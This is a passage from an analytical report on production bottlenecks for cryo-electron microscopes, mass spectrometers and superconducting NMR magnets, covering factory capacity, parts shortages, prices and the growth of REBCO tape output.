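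Figures for electron microscopes in general are much larger. Brno Region's *Nano World* (2025) reports that Thermo Fisher's plant in Brno, Czech Republic, shipped 1,404 in 2024. That total covers all types, including some that cost only a few million Czech crowns (a few hundred thousand dollars at most). More than half of the company's microscopes go to the semiconductor industry.

Thermo Fisher builds high-end transmission electron microscopes in a former Philips factory in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. The company's job advertisement *Director Operations Electron Microscopy, Eindhoven* describes the work as low-volume and made to order, with many variants. Another advertisement, *Sr Test Technician*, puts the manufacturing team at about 100 people.

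Thermo Fisher has already tried to expand its Eindhoven site. In 2021 it bought the building next door to add 1,100 square metres. Roos reported in *Thermo Fisher Scientific expands Eindhoven facility* that this would make the manufacturing area about 20% larger. In 2022 the company learned that the overloaded Dutch electricity grid couldn't supply all the extra power it wanted. By mid-2024, BOM reports, it expected to wait another three years for a bigger connection. It had meanwhile saved enough energy to start production in part of the new building, where it designed, built and commissioned a clean room in four months, but it still couldn't use the whole building.

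Thermo Fisher is expanding on a larger scale in Brno. Construction of a centre with 60,000 square metres of floor space, including 5,500 square metres of clean rooms, began in May 2025, according to Property Forum's *New scientific and innovation centre to be built in Brno* (2025). It was due to be completed in the second half of 2026, with 35% of its capacity going to research and development (CzechTrade, *American company Thermo Fisher is expanding its presence in the Czech Republic*, 2025). The planned construction time is a little shorter than the two years Koeva Brooks found for the average new plant, but it excludes the time between announcement and groundbreaking.

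JEOL is also investing. Envalith, which summarises company filings, reports that JEOL added ¥20.2 billion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in the year to March 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before. Unfinished construction rose from ¥1.2 billion to ¥12.8 billion, so much of the new capacity wasn't yet in use.

Structural biologists may benefit little from this. Both companies also sell to chip manufacturers, who are expanding because of AI and can usually pay more than a university. Over the next few years, the companies may use the same factories and suppliers to build microscopes for inspecting chips instead.

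Output can rise faster than these building projects suggest, at least when measured by turnover. The combined turnover of the electron microscope makers around Brno rose by about 40%, from 23 billion crowns in 2022 to more than 32 billion in 2023, according to Brno Region's *Laboratories of Nobel Prize holders and chip-producing giants* (2024). The number of microscopes probably rose by less, because higher prices, a shift towards more expensive models and the delivery of delayed orders could each account for part of the increase.

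### From order to first data

Lengyel told Buntz that a cryo-electron microscope takes about nine months to a year to build. Meanwhile the customer prepares a room, which often takes just as long. Vibration, stray magnetic fields, noise and changes in temperature blur the image, so the room may need shielding, new air conditioning or a separate foundation. The whole process, from purchase to installation, can take about a year and a half.

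Because the two longest steps run side by side, the schedule is roughly:

time to first data = purchase + the longer of (building the microscope, preparing the room) + delivery and installation

If the longer of the two takes nine to twelve months, the other steps take six to nine.

*A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility* (2026) describes how Montana State University prepared a site for a microscope it ordered in 2019. The university already had a ground floor with isolated foundations, but it still had to shrink and move an X-ray crystallography laboratory to make space for microscope, equipment and control rooms. The budget, excluding the renovation, was $3.46 million and covered a Thermo Fisher microscope with a detector from another company, Gatan. Sites that need a new building take longer to prepare. The Czech Academy of Sciences' *New Center for Electron Microscopy in Brno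 opens its doors* (2025) reports that the purpose-built centre was under construction from 2022 to 2024.

Drug companies that rent space may be on an upper floor, where they can't dig a trench to isolate the microscope. Thermo Fisher designed the Glacios 3, a 200 kV model launched in March 2026, partly for these tenants. The machine has five layers of insulation against noise and heat. Buyers can add a base that counteracts vibration, and sensors that detect and cancel magnetic interference. A built-in telescopic hoist lets the microscope fit under an ordinary American ceiling of 2.7 metres. It needs a room of only 4.2 by 3.8 metres, according to Buntz (2026), in *Thermo Fisher’s Glacios 3 Cryo-TEM targets the renovation barrier*.

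Thermo Fisher says these features would have made renovation unnecessary at 80–95% of the sites it surveyed for electron microscopes over the past decade. This figure is hypothetical rather than based on customers' experience. The surveyed sites may also be better than average, because institutions with clearly unsuitable buildings might never have asked for a survey.

Even if the figure is right, the Glacios 3 won't shorten most waits by much. A customer who no longer has to renovate still waits nine months to a year for the factory to build the microscope. The design saves substantial time only where renovating the room would have taken longer than building the microscope. It also lowers the cost and makes cryo-EM possible in buildings that couldn't have housed it before, so it is likely to bring in more orders, which would lengthen the factory's queue.

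### If orders doubled

The makers' production capacity would probably limit deliveries first. As the queue grew, room preparation would matter less, because most customers would finish the room long before the microscope arrived.

Thermo Fisher might have some surge capacity in Eindhoven. Its advertisement for a test technician offers a Monday-to-Friday daytime schedule, which suggests that at least part of the factory is idle at night and on weekends. Adding a night shift shouldn't require a much bigger electricity connection, because it would use power after the day shift had finished. But the company would have to find and train dozens of people to assemble and test electron optics. It would also need more parts, and BOM says it shares specialist suppliers in the region with the chip-tool maker ASML. Those suppliers may already be short of capacity, since chip-tool makers reported long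 waits for precision parts this year.

Filter production could be just as hard to increase. Doubling the 2019 market would take another 100 to 120 filters a year, about four times the most that CEOS planned to make. Thermo Fisher and Gatan would have to build nearly all of them.

It is less clear how fast detector output could rise. The estimates of three to ten years are for a firm that has to design a detector from scratch. Gatan and Thermo Fisher already have designs, and a few hundred sensor chips a year is a very small order for a chip factory, so they could probably double their output much sooner than a new firm could enter the market. Neither publishes its capacity, however. A fault or shortage at either company would leave customers with few alternatives.

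A shortage of trained operators limits how much a microscope produces more than it delays delivery. Thermo Fisher told the CMA in 2019 that running one typically took somebody with a PhD, that most such people worked for existing customers, and that this held back sales. The company had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that the merger would make microscopes easier to use. But JEOL's launch announcement also mentions a scarcity of expert operators, and *Best practice*, a 2023 guide to running a mid-sized facility, calls recruiting staff "of utmost importance".

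The need for skilled staff seems to be becoming less of a limit. Thermo Fisher's *Financing a cryo-EM laboratory* (2021) recommends one full-time employee per microscope, so an extra 100 to 240 high-end machines a year would require only 100 to 240 more people a year worldwide. *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* (2025) reports that beginners learned to run a 100 kV machine on their own within a month of regular use. Software now also chooses where on a sample to take pictures, which used to occupy an expert. In May the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dalian Scientists Develop World's First AI-driven Microscope* (2026) announced a transmission microscope that loads, images and analyses samples with nobody present. But preparing a good frozen sample is still difficult, and most proteins need many attempts.

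Even if makers doubled their output immediately, the number of microscopes in use would take years to double. An electron microscope lasts about ten years. If makers have been selling 100 a year for a decade, about 1,000 are in use and 100 are retired each year. Raising sales to 200 adds a net 100 a year, so the total takes ten years to double. It would take somewhat less time if sales had been growing, because fewer old machines would be due for retirement.

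Laboratories could get more data sooner by using existing microscopes better. Thermo Fisher claims up to 25% higher throughput for the Krios 5 than for earlier models, and JEOL says its new machines can take about 1,000 images an hour and run unattended for longer. Researchers could also check their samples on 100 kV or converted older microscopes, and save the 300 kV ones for samples that are ready. But a conversion or a good 100 kV microscope still needs a direct detector, so this approach would shift many of the extra orders from microscope factories to the few companies that make detectors.

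## What limits the production of mass spectrometers?

Mass spectrometers identify molecules by weighing them. Chemists use them to check that a reaction made the right product, and biologists use them to list the thousands of proteins in a cell. Six large companies make mass spectrometers, whereas one company sells most cryo-electron microscopes. The six are Thermo Fisher, Agilent, Waters, Bruker, Shimadzu and SCIEX, which belongs to Danaher. A laboratory that can't wait for one company's model can often buy another's. However, the six depend on many of the same kinds of electronic and vacuum parts, so a shortage can delay several of them at once, as happened in 2021 and 2022.

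### Weighing a molecule

Most samples are mixtures, so they usually go first through a chromatograph, which pushes them through a narrow column so that the components come out one after another. According to Waters' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2022, the great majority of the company's mass spectrometers take their samples from a liquid chromatograph. Gas chromatographs handle substances that evaporate easily, and many use helium to carry the sample.

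The ion source then charges the molecules, turning them into ions that electric fields can steer. In electrospray, the usual method for liquids, a high voltage breaks the liquid into charged droplets, which evaporate and leave charged molecules behind. Other sources fire a laser at a solid sample, or break the sample into single atoms with a hot plasma, which is useful for finding traces of metal.

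The analyser sorts the ions by their mass divided by their charge. In a time-of-flight analyser, a voltage accelerates the ions into an empty tube, and the lighter ones reach the far end first:

flight time = tube length × √(mass / (2 × charge × voltage))

An ion with a single charge and a mass of 1,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom) crosses a one-metre tube in about 16 microseconds after being accelerated through 20,000 volts. An ion one dalton heavier arrives 8 billionths of a second later. To tell the two apart, the instrument needs a very steady voltage and electronics that can take a billion or more readings a second.

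In most designs the ions finally hit an electron multiplier. Each ion knocks a few electrons out of the multiplier's surface, those electrons knock out more, and the cascade grows into a pulse large enough to measure. A chip called an analogue-to-digital converter turns the pulse into numbers for the software. The analyser and detector sit in a vacuum, because the ions would otherwise collide with air.

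### Which analysers have only one maker?

Agilent, Bruker, SCIEX, Shimadzu and Waters sell time-of-flight instruments, as do smaller makers such as LECO and JEOL. Many companies also make quadrupole analysers, which apply oscillating voltages to four parallel rods so that only ions with a chosen mass-to-charge ratio get through. Laboratories use quadrupoles for much of the world's routine testing, such as checking food for pesticides. Fewer companies make ion traps, which hold ions in place and release them by mass.

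Thermo Fisher is the only supplier of the Orbitrap, which protein researchers use heavily. Inside it, ions circle a spindle-shaped electrode while swinging back and forth along it, and lighter ions swing faster. The instrument calculates their masses from the frequencies of the tiny currents they induce, which it can measure very precisely.

Bruker is the main maker of magnetic resonance mass spectrometers, and perhaps the only large one left. Bruker (2026) describes the resolution and accuracy of these instruments as the highest currently achievable in mass spectrometry. The ions circle inside a superconducting magnet, so production also depends on the supply of these magnets.

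Laboratories can partly avoid depending on an analyser with a single supplier, since both Bruker and Waters sell advanced time-of-flight instruments for protein research. But a laboratory that switches has to develop new methods, and its new data may not be fully comparable with the old. A drug company that has validated a test on one make of instrument may have to repeat the validation on another.

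Advanced mass spectrometers sell in small numbers. Customers had installed just over 600 of Bruker's timsTOF instruments by the end of 2022, according to Insider Monkey's *Bruker Corporation (NASDAQ:BRKR) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). That is about 100 a year since the first model appeared in 2016.

### The parts that makers buy

Bruker says it typically makes critical components itself and buys the rest, some of them from a single supplier or a small group of suppliers. Its examples, which come from its whole range of instruments and not just mass spectrometers, include ceramics, robotics and infrared optics.

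Waters builds its mass spectrometers in Wilmslow, England, and Wexford, Ireland. Another English plant and long-standing contractors make some of the modules, and outside firms make the circuit boards. Waters' own engineers then assemble, calibrate and test each instrument. The company buys most materials from several suppliers but depends on limited or single sources for "a number of items", which it doesn't name in its report.

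Four kinds of bought-in part matter to nearly every maker.

| Part | What it does | Suppliers include | Use in the chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbomolecular pump | Keeps a high vacuum with fast-spinning blades | Pfeiffer, Edwards, Leybold, Agilent, Shimadzu | Heavy, in tools that etch and coat wafers |
| High-voltage power supply | Provides the steady voltages that steer ions | Spellman, XP Power, Advanced Energy | Heavy, in many chip-making tools |
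| Programmable chip | Controls the timing and processes the detector's signal | AMD, Altera, Lattice, Microchip | Heavy, in chip-testing machines |
| Electron multiplier | Turns one ion into a measurable pulse | Hamamatsu, Exosens, Adaptas | Light |

Mass spectrometer makers have fewer independent pump suppliers than brands to choose from, because Edwards and Leybold both belong to the Swedish group Atlas Copco. Agilent and Shimadzu make pumps themselves, so they may be less exposed to a shortage than other mass spectrometer makers.

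Programmable chips are probably the hardest of the four to replace. Using another firm's pump may require only a new mounting and controller, but changing chip supplier can mean redesigning the circuit board and rewriting code that engineers wrote for one family of chips.

Few companies make electron multipliers, and other industries buy few of them. The multipliers also wear out with use, especially in laboratories that run around the clock, so some of the supply goes to replacements instead of new instruments.

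### The electronics shortage of 2021–2022

Demand for electronics jumped during the pandemic, and several chip plants lost output at about the same time. Lake Shore Cryotronics, an Ohio instrument maker, told Physics Today that a fire at a Japanese company in March 2021 had delayed its analogue-to-digital converters. Water shortages in Taiwan and staff shortages in Malaysia held up other chips. The lead time for Lake Shore's electronic components rose from 8–10 weeks to 52 weeks.

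Lake Shore makes other instruments, but mass spectrometers need the same sort of converters. Waters reported shortages of some electronic components in 2022. A European instrument maker told Physics Today, on condition of anonymity, that it was "limping along" for lack of components. It added that every company had this problem but few wanted to admit it, so public accounts may understate the delays.

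Instrument makers are small customers for chip companies, which probably made matters worse. A physicist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had a similar problem when trying to buy a die to punch holes in metal plates. None of the vendors who replied wanted the order, which was worth less than $100,000.

Lake Shore responded by looking for alternative parts and considering which instruments to concentrate on. A substitute chip often doesn't fit the old circuit board, so engineers may have to redesign the board, change the software and check that the instrument still measures accurately. Bruker held larger stocks. The time between paying for its materials and being paid by customers rose by 21 days in 2022, to 229 days. The company attributed the increase to the need to "cushion supply chain risks".

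In June 2023 LECO, an American maker of mass spectrometers and equipment for testing metals, warned customers to expect mass spectrometers 6 to 10 weeks later than the quoted shipping time (*Updates Regarding Instrument Delivery*, 2023). The company had looked for new vendors, and it attributed the delay to heavy orders and the time needed to check that the new vendors' parts were good enough. One vendor's delays added 3 to 12 months to the wait for the MSX series, which prepares metal samples for examination. LECO would not guarantee any delivery dates.

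Even so, the large makers' sales grew during the shortage. Waters (2022) reported that its instrument sales in the first quarter of 2022 were 26% higher than a year earlier, excluding currency changes, with strong growth in mass spectrometers. Over the whole year, total sales rose 12% on the same basis (Waters, 2023). Higher prices account for some of this growth, but probably less than half. Waters' workforce also grew, from 7,400 at the end of 2020 to 8,200 at the end of 2022.

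Bruker received orders faster than it could fill them. Statementdog's *Bruker Corp (BRKR) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an investor call, records that orders and backlog for its scientific instruments each rose by a high-teens percentage in 2021. In 2022, the division that makes its mass spectrometers had revenue of $822 million and a book-to-bill ratio above 1.1. New orders therefore exceeded deliveries by at least $82 million, a tenth of a year's output, which would add five weeks or more to the average wait. The division also sells infrared instruments and medical tests, so the delay for mass spectrometers alone could have been longer or shorter.

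Five to ten extra weeks is a short delay for a purchase of this size. Bruker says its sales cycle for academic and high-end research products usually takes 3 to 24 months, so many of these customers probably spent longer deciding what to buy than the shortage delayed them. The delay would have been worse for a laboratory that needed to replace a broken instrument.

Deliveries were slow to return to normal. In February 2023, Bruker's chief executive, Frank Laukien, expected supply problems to last until the end of that year, and until early 2024 for some electronics. If he was right, the disruption lasted nearly three years from the fire in Japan.

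By then, demand had also weakened. Insider Monkey's *Agilent Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:A) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* records that in November 2022 Agilent had an unusually large backlog, mostly of instruments, and very few cancellations, which suggests that few of its orders were phantom. Yet a year later Agilent reported that quarterly revenue had fallen by 9.7%, excluding currency changes and acquisitions. Some customers had probably replaced their instruments early, so they had less to buy in 2023. Agilent's backlog could therefore have shrunk even if output had not increased.

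### What happened to prices

Prices rose much less than lead times. The US producer price index for laboratory analytical instruments, which tracks what American makers receive for their products, rose 23.5% between January 2020 and February 2026, from 159.6 to 197.1 (Buntz, 2026, *Lab equipment is 23.5% more expensive than it was in January 2020*). The index was flat through much of 2020 and 2021, then rose 6.6% in 2022, its steepest yearly rise. Since then it has risen 3–5% a year, with a spike in late 2025 and early 2026.

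The index rose about as much as American consumer prices in 2022, so instruments hardly became more expensive relative to other goods. Makers dealt with the shortage mainly by making customers wait. The index may also have lagged, because an instrument ordered at a fixed price in 2021 could enter the index at that price when it shipped in 2022.

American laboratories may have paid more than the index implies, because it excludes imports. By mid-2025, Buntz reports, US tariffs on Chinese-made laboratory equipment had reached 55%, or 70% for instruments containing a lot of steel. Tariffs and currency changes together cut Thermo Fisher's operating margin by about 0.8 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Henderson (2026), in *Thermo Fisher Kicks Off 2026 with New Instruments, AI Push*. The company said inflation was appearing first in transport, and its forecast included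 an allowance in case oil prices raised costs further.

### Is the AI boom taking the same parts?

Data centres and chip factories now buy large amounts of the electronics used in mass spectrometers, and this has affected at least one manufacturer. In May 2026, Agilent expected semiconductor-related inflation in the second half of the year, according to Awesome Capital (2026), an investment blog. In August, the summary in Statementdog's *安捷倫 (A) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* listed demand for memory chips and conflict in the Middle East as continuing pressures on Agilent's costs.

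So far these pressures look manageable. Agilent still forecast a gross margin of 54.9% for the year, up 1.8 percentage points from the year before, helped by price increases. Its instrument revenue grew by a high single-digit percentage in the quarter. Waters' instrument sales rose 8% in the second quarter (AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Waters Corp Earnings Call*). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Waters (WAT) Q3 2026* (2026) reported in November that Waters' revenue had grown 10%, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. A severe shortage of parts would probably have lowered these figures.

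Order figures are harder to interpret because they don't separate strong demand from slow production. Agilent's instrument orders have matched or exceeded its sales for ten quarters in a row, and Waters' orders are also outpacing sales. Bruker had $2.57 billion of undelivered orders at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. But that total covers the whole company, including superconducting wire sold on multi-year contracts, and a weaker dollar would have raised the value of orders in other currencies.

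Chipmakers also buy plasma mass spectrometers, which they use to look for traces of metal that would ruin a wafer. Memory shortages raise Agilent's costs, but in February 2026 its chief executive, Padraig McDonnell, said they were also encouraging chipmakers to invest, which increased demand for the company's atomic spectroscopy instruments (MarketBeat).

Agilent started shipping a new plasma mass spectrometer, the 9500, in late July. By its August call, output had passed the company's target for that stage, although Agilent didn't publish the number of instruments. The fast start suggests that an established maker can raise production of a new model quickly when it has planned for the demand and secured the parts.

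AI-driven biology is also adding to demand. Thermo Fisher's chief executive, Marc Casper, told investors in April that some very large laboratories now run experiments mainly to collect data for biology models, and want instruments that are easier to automate. Demand from universities and government laboratories was weak at the time, which would have left makers with more capacity to serve these customers.

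Instrument makers can protect themselves against a chip shortage fairly cheaply by stockpiling chips. Suppose a company builds 500 mass spectrometers a year and each needs four of a particular $100 chip. A year's supply costs $200,000, and many high-end instruments each sell for more than that. But the company has to buy the chips before the shortage starts, when it can't know which of the hundreds of parts on its circuit boards will run out.

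Vacuum pumps are bulkier and more expensive to stockpile than chips. Chip-tool makers, which are already short of precision parts, buy many more turbomolecular pumps than instrument makers. There is little public evidence that mass spectrometer makers are short of pumps yet. If chip factories keep expanding, pumps could limit mass spectrometer production more than chips do, because pump makers need more precision machining and trained assemblers to increase output.

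## Who makes superconducting magnets and the wire inside them?

Chemists routinely identify what they have made with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometers, which show how the atoms in a molecule are connected. The main component of a spectrometer is a superconducting magnet. Bruker, the largest maker, winds its own magnets and also produces some of the wire. It can build hundreds of ordinary magnets a year but has delivered only a few of the most powerful ones each year. Those need REBCO tape, a superconductor whose output has grown about tenfold in a few years because of demand from fusion companies.

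### Why the field has to be so exact

The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, they respond to radio waves at a frequency proportional to the field:

frequency in megahertz = 42.6 × field in tesla

Chemists name NMR magnets by this frequency, so a 1.2 gigahertz (GHz) magnet has a field of 28.2 tesla (T), roughly ten to twenty times that of a hospital scanner. The electrons around each nucleus shield it slightly from the field, so hydrogen atoms in different parts of a molecule respond at frequencies that differ by a few parts per million. Chemists work out the molecule's structure from these differences. A stronger field spreads the signals further apart.

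The field of an NMR magnet must be nearly uniform across the sample, or the signals would blur together. *Perspective in NMR* (Mineev, 2025), a talk on Bruker's magnets, gives the requirement as one part in a billion over a cylinder 20 mm long and 5 mm wide. At 1.2 GHz, that is about one hertz, and neighbouring signals can be only a few hertz apart. Strong magnets for physics experiments can be much less uniform. According to Bird's *The NHMFL 40 T All-SC Magnet Project*, the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory (MagLab) is designing a 40 T magnet whose field may vary by 500 parts per million over a centimetre, which is 500,000 times looser than the NMR requirement.

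The field must also stay steady for experiments that run for hours or days. Mineev's limit is a drift of ten parts per billion an hour, at which a magnet would take about 110 years to lose 1% of its field. Power supplies fluctuate too much for this. Engineers instead charge the coil, close it into a loop and disconnect the supply, and the current keeps circulating because a superconductor has no resistance. The joints between lengths of wire do have a little resistance, however, so the current slowly decays:

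fraction of the field lost per second = resistance of the loop / inductance of the magnet

Inductance measures how strongly a coil opposes changes in its current. The joints in a magnet with an inductance of 100 henries can have a total resistance of only about 0.3 billionths of an ohm.

### Three superconductors in one magnet

Every superconductor carries less current as the magnetic field around it rises. Bruker uses niobium-titanium, the cheapest and easiest to use, in all its superconducting NMR magnets. It adds coils of niobium-tin above 10 T and REBCO above about 23 T. The coils are nested, with REBCO in the middle, where the field is strongest, niobium-tin around it, and niobium-titanium on the outside. Liquid helium cools them all.

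| NMR magnet | Field | Conductor | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 425 MHz | Up to 10 T | Niobium-titanium | Routine production |
| About 425 MHz to 1.0 GHz | 10 to 23.5 T | Niobium-titanium and niobium-tin | Routine production, except near the top |
| Compact 1.0 GHz | 23.5 T | Both, plus REBCO | 3 installed |
| 1.1 and 1.2 GHz | 25.9 and 28.2 T | Both, plus REBCO | 15 installed |
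| 1.3 GHz | 30.55 T | Both, plus REBCO | Prototype tested in 2024 |

Magnets are harder to make from niobium-tin wire than from niobium-titanium wire, which is ready to use when it leaves the factory. Niobium-tin wire usually isn't, because the superconducting compound forms only when the wire is heated above 600 °C, and it is then very brittle. Manufacturers therefore usually wind the coil before heating it. They can't unwind and repair the coil after heating, according to the US National Academies' review *The Current Status and Future Direction of High-Magnetic-Field Science and Technology* (2024).

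REBCO comes as a flat tape, which bends easily in one direction and hardly at all in the other. The superconducting layer is one or two thousandths of a millimetre thick, about 1% of the tape. The rest is mostly copper and a strong nickel alloy.

### Hundreds of ordinary magnets, a few strong ones

Mineev puts Bruker's capacity at more than 500 NMR magnets a year across three sites in Switzerland, Germany and France. The range starts with an 80 MHz benchtop model. Bruker's newest benchtop instrument has a permanent magnet and needs no helium, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Bruker Unveils New NMR Products & Workflow Solutions at ENC 2026* (2026). If the 500 includes benchtop magnets, Bruker's capacity for superconducting ones is lower than that figure.

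Bruker had installed 15 magnets of 1.1 and 1.2 GHz by April 2025. That is about three a year since the first in 2019, less than 1% of its total capacity. Deliveries have sped up, though. A Bruker abstract published by the IEEE CSC (2023) reports only six, so the other nine probably followed in about two years.

The gap exists partly because few institutions can afford such an instrument and partly for technical reasons. A strong magnet stores a great deal of energy. If one spot warms up and stops superconducting, which engineers call a quench, the energy turns to heat and can wreck the coil. Bird compares a megajoule of stored energy to a stick of dynamite and lists test coils that quenches destroyed at two Japanese institutions and at MIT, where the coil stored less than a tenth of a megajoule.

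Bruker started its REBCO programme before 2010 and took about a decade to deliver the first magnet. The next step, a 1.3 GHz prototype, was quicker because Bruker could reuse much of the design. The prototype, which Bruker (2025) announced in April 2025, fits in the same helium vessel as the 1.2 GHz magnet.

REBCO can also make existing instruments easier to house. Bruker's compact 1.0 GHz magnet weighs less than a third as much as its older one, boils off less than a third as much helium and fits in a single-storey laboratory. Laboratories that could not house the older magnet may now order the compact one, which would add to demand for REBCO tape.

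### Who else makes NMR magnets?

JEOL, the Japanese microscope maker, also sells NMR spectrometers, and the Japanese firm JASTEC has supplied magnets for them. Agilent became a major competitor when it bought the American instrument maker Varian in 2010, but it left the NMR business in 2014. JEOL is now the only other long-established supplier for a laboratory that can't wait for a high-field spectrometer from Bruker.

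Several other companies could in principle enter the market. The National Academies name Oxford Instruments, Cryogenic and Cryomagnetics among the firms that sell research magnets above 10 T. But a newcomer would also need to achieve the field uniformity that NMR requires, make nearly perfect joints, and build the electronics and software for a complete spectrometer.

A strong magnet does not necessarily have a uniform field, as Bird's list of magnets shows. In 2023 the Institute of Electrical Engineering in Beijing put a 30 T REBCO magnet into service, stronger than anything Bruker had delivered. It also built a 27 T magnet whose field varies by 12 parts per million over a centimetre, thousands of times more than high-resolution NMR allows. Bird counts only one commercial supplier of magnets around 30 T, and it makes them only for NMR.

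### Niobium and the wire makers

Both of the older superconductors contain niobium. According to the National Academies, CBMM of Brazil supplies more than 80% of it. Their figure comes from a 2013 news article, so CBMM's share may have changed. Other mines operate in Brazil and Canada.

Growth in NMR is unlikely to exhaust the supply of niobium. Mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and steelmakers use most of it. Factories make only hundreds of tonnes of niobium-titanium wire a year, mostly for hospital scanners. The danger is a long stoppage at CBMM, which would affect every wire maker at once.

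The National Academies found several stable suppliers of niobium-titanium wire, but very few of niobium-tin, which costs several times as much. Only Bruker could make the grade that carries the most current. Bruker gained much of this capability in 2016 by buying Oxford Superconducting Technology. A rival magnet maker that wants the best niobium-tin wire must buy it from Bruker, the market leader. JEOL and Hitachi once similarly faced having to buy microscope parts from Thermo Fisher. The magnet maker could use ordinary wire instead, but one common type carries only about half as much current, so the coil would have to be bigger.

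Bruker's lead may not last. The same review reports that JASTEC had recently used a different method to make wire approaching the top grade. Experimental wire from the American firm Hyper Tech and its research partners had met the target for a proposed particle collider. Neither company was yet making such wire in quantity.

Sumitomo Electric stopped making a third material, Bi-2223 tape, in 2024 because demand was so low, according to the National Academies. Magnets of 25 and 26 T in Japan and China contain this tape. Shanghai Superconductor's draft prospectus (2025) for a planned share sale still lists Sumitomo as the main Bi-2223 producer but gives no output. The market is tiny either way, with world sales of all bismuth-based superconductors at no more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), according to the Chinese tape maker's prospectus. Magnet designers who need a high-temperature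 superconductor in quantity therefore have to use REBCO.

### How REBCO output grew tenfold

In the most common method of making REBCO tape, a factory first coats a polished ribbon of nickel alloy with thin layers that will align the REBCO crystals. A powerful laser then vaporises a block of REBCO, and the vapour settles on the moving ribbon. Finally, the factory adds silver and copper. A run can last more than ten hours, and a small drift in temperature or gas pressure can spoil the tape.

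Fusion companies want REBCO because it makes stronger magnets, which allow a smaller reactor. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems needed about 10,000 km of 4 mm wide tape for its demonstration reactor, SPARC, according to *Commercial compact fusion triggered REBCO tape industry* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). That equals about 3,300 km of the 12 mm wide tape that factories usually make and then slit.

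Shanghai Superconductor's prospectus gives the best public record of the growth, with all lengths converted to 12 mm tape.

| Year | Capacity (km) | Output (km) | Share of capacity used | Sold (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 257 | 109 | 42% | 69 |
| 2023 | 439 | 356 | 81% | 228 |
| 2024 | 1,334 | 1,106 | 83% | 955 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,203 | 452 | 38% | 211 |

The company's output rose tenfold in two years because its capacity grew about fivefold and it used twice as large a share of that capacity. The drop in 2025 looks worse than it was, because the company had built up 646 km of unfinished tape for orders it expected later in the year. Including that tape, it used 91% of its capacity.

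Faraday Factory Japan, which made most of its early sales to fusion companies, also grew tenfold. Its output rose from 100 km of 12 mm tape a year to 1,000 km, according to a company talk (Faraday Factory Japan, 2024). It went from two machines for depositing the superconductor, each making 50 km a year, to five, each making 200 km. Adding machines multiplied output by 2.5, and running them faster, with fewer stoppages and less waste, multiplied it by four. By July 2024 each machine could make 250 km a year, and the company had demonstrated 350 km.

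Faraday opened a new factory building in April 2024. Petrykin and Molodyk (2025), who work at Faraday, say SPARC and other fusion projects drove the expansion. The parent company's chief executive, Sergey Samoilenkov, says a new tape factory takes two to three years (Scott-Mearns, 2025, in *3 Key Insights*). That is slightly longer than the average Koeva Brooks found for new plants in general.

By mid-2025 Zhao and colleagues counted about 15 tape makers, with a combined capacity of more than 5,000 km of 12 mm tape a year. Actual output was probably well below that. According to Shanghai Superconductor's prospectus, only two companies, itself and Faraday, had passed 1,000 km a year, while most of the others made tens or hundreds of km.

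Manufacturers plan much larger increases. *参股公司上海超导申报 IPO* (2025), a stockbroker's report, says Shanghai Superconductor's next expansion will add 6,000 km a year. A broker's 2026 report on the cable maker Yongding says its subsidiary Eastern Superconductor is targeting 15,000 km of capacity this year, but doesn't state the width. Eastern's 2024 sales were only 11 million yuan, less than a twentieth of Shanghai Superconductor's, so this target deserves caution.

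REBCO shows that production of a specialised material can grow very fast, but its makers had been developing it for years before demand rose. American work on industrial REBCO began around 1990, and the main government programme ended in 2010 because electricity companies weren't buying. Shanghai Superconductor was founded in 2011 and was still losing money in 2023. When fusion orders came, the companies already had a working process that they could speed up and copy. Their output was also very low at first, and a tenfold rise from 100 km a year takes only a handful of extra machines.

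Tape makers also face bottlenecks. Zhao and colleagues name high-power lasers and large REBCO blocks as the main costs, and manufacturers use less than half of each block. Shanghai Superconductor used to depend on imported production machines, and a broken part could take months to repair. It now designs its own machines but still imports some components and raw materials.

### What happened to the price?

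Molodyk (2024), in *Production of 2G HTS tape at Faraday Factory Japan*, reports that the company's selling price halved with each tenfold rise in production and sales, over more than a decade. The rule is easier to compare with other products when expressed per doubling. A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings, because 2 to the power 3.32 is 10. If each doubling multiplies the price by f, then:

f^3.32 = 0.5, so f = 0.81

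Each doubling of volume therefore lowers the price by about 19%.

Shanghai Superconductor's accounts allow a rough check of Faraday's rule. The company sold 14 times as much tape in 2024 as in 2022, which should have cut the price by 55% under the rule. But its revenue per metre of 12 mm tape fell by only about a third, from roughly 360 to 240 yuan. Its gross margin rose from 23% to 61%, which suggests that the cost of making a metre fell by around two-thirds and that customers received only part of the saving. In the first half of 2025, revenue per metre rose back to about 307 yuan, although a different mix of products could explain this.

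Higher volume alone probably won't make the tape cheap. Zhao and colleagues give a typical price of about $20 a metre for 4 mm tape that carries at least 200 amperes in a 20 T field at 20 degrees above absolute zero. That comes to $100 per kiloampere-metre, the amount of tape that carries 1,000 amperes over one metre. The industry's near-term target is $50, which by Faraday's rule would take ten times the volume. The long-term target is $10 to $20, and reaching even $20 would take about 200 times the volume. Makers will also have to get more current through each tape, which lowers the price per kiloampere-metre.

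### Why total kilometres overstate the supply

Mineev says Bruker typically needs unbroken pieces of 300 to 900 metres, with no weak spots, because every joint adds resistance. In Shanghai Superconductor's comparison of tape makers, the lowest joint resistance is 20 billionths of an ohm for a joint of one square centimetre. A joint 4 mm wide and 10 cm long (4 square centimetres) would therefore have a resistance of about 5 billionths of an ohm. The 100-henry magnet described earlier could tolerate only about 0.3 billionths in total. Bruker has developed its own jointing techniques, but it still winds its coils to use as few joints as possible.

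A weak spot, or dropout, is a short stretch of tape that carries less current than the rest. Bruker insulates its tape, so the current can't go round a dropout. Longer pieces are much more likely to contain one. If dropouts occur at random, then:

chance of a clean piece = e^(−length / average distance between dropouts)

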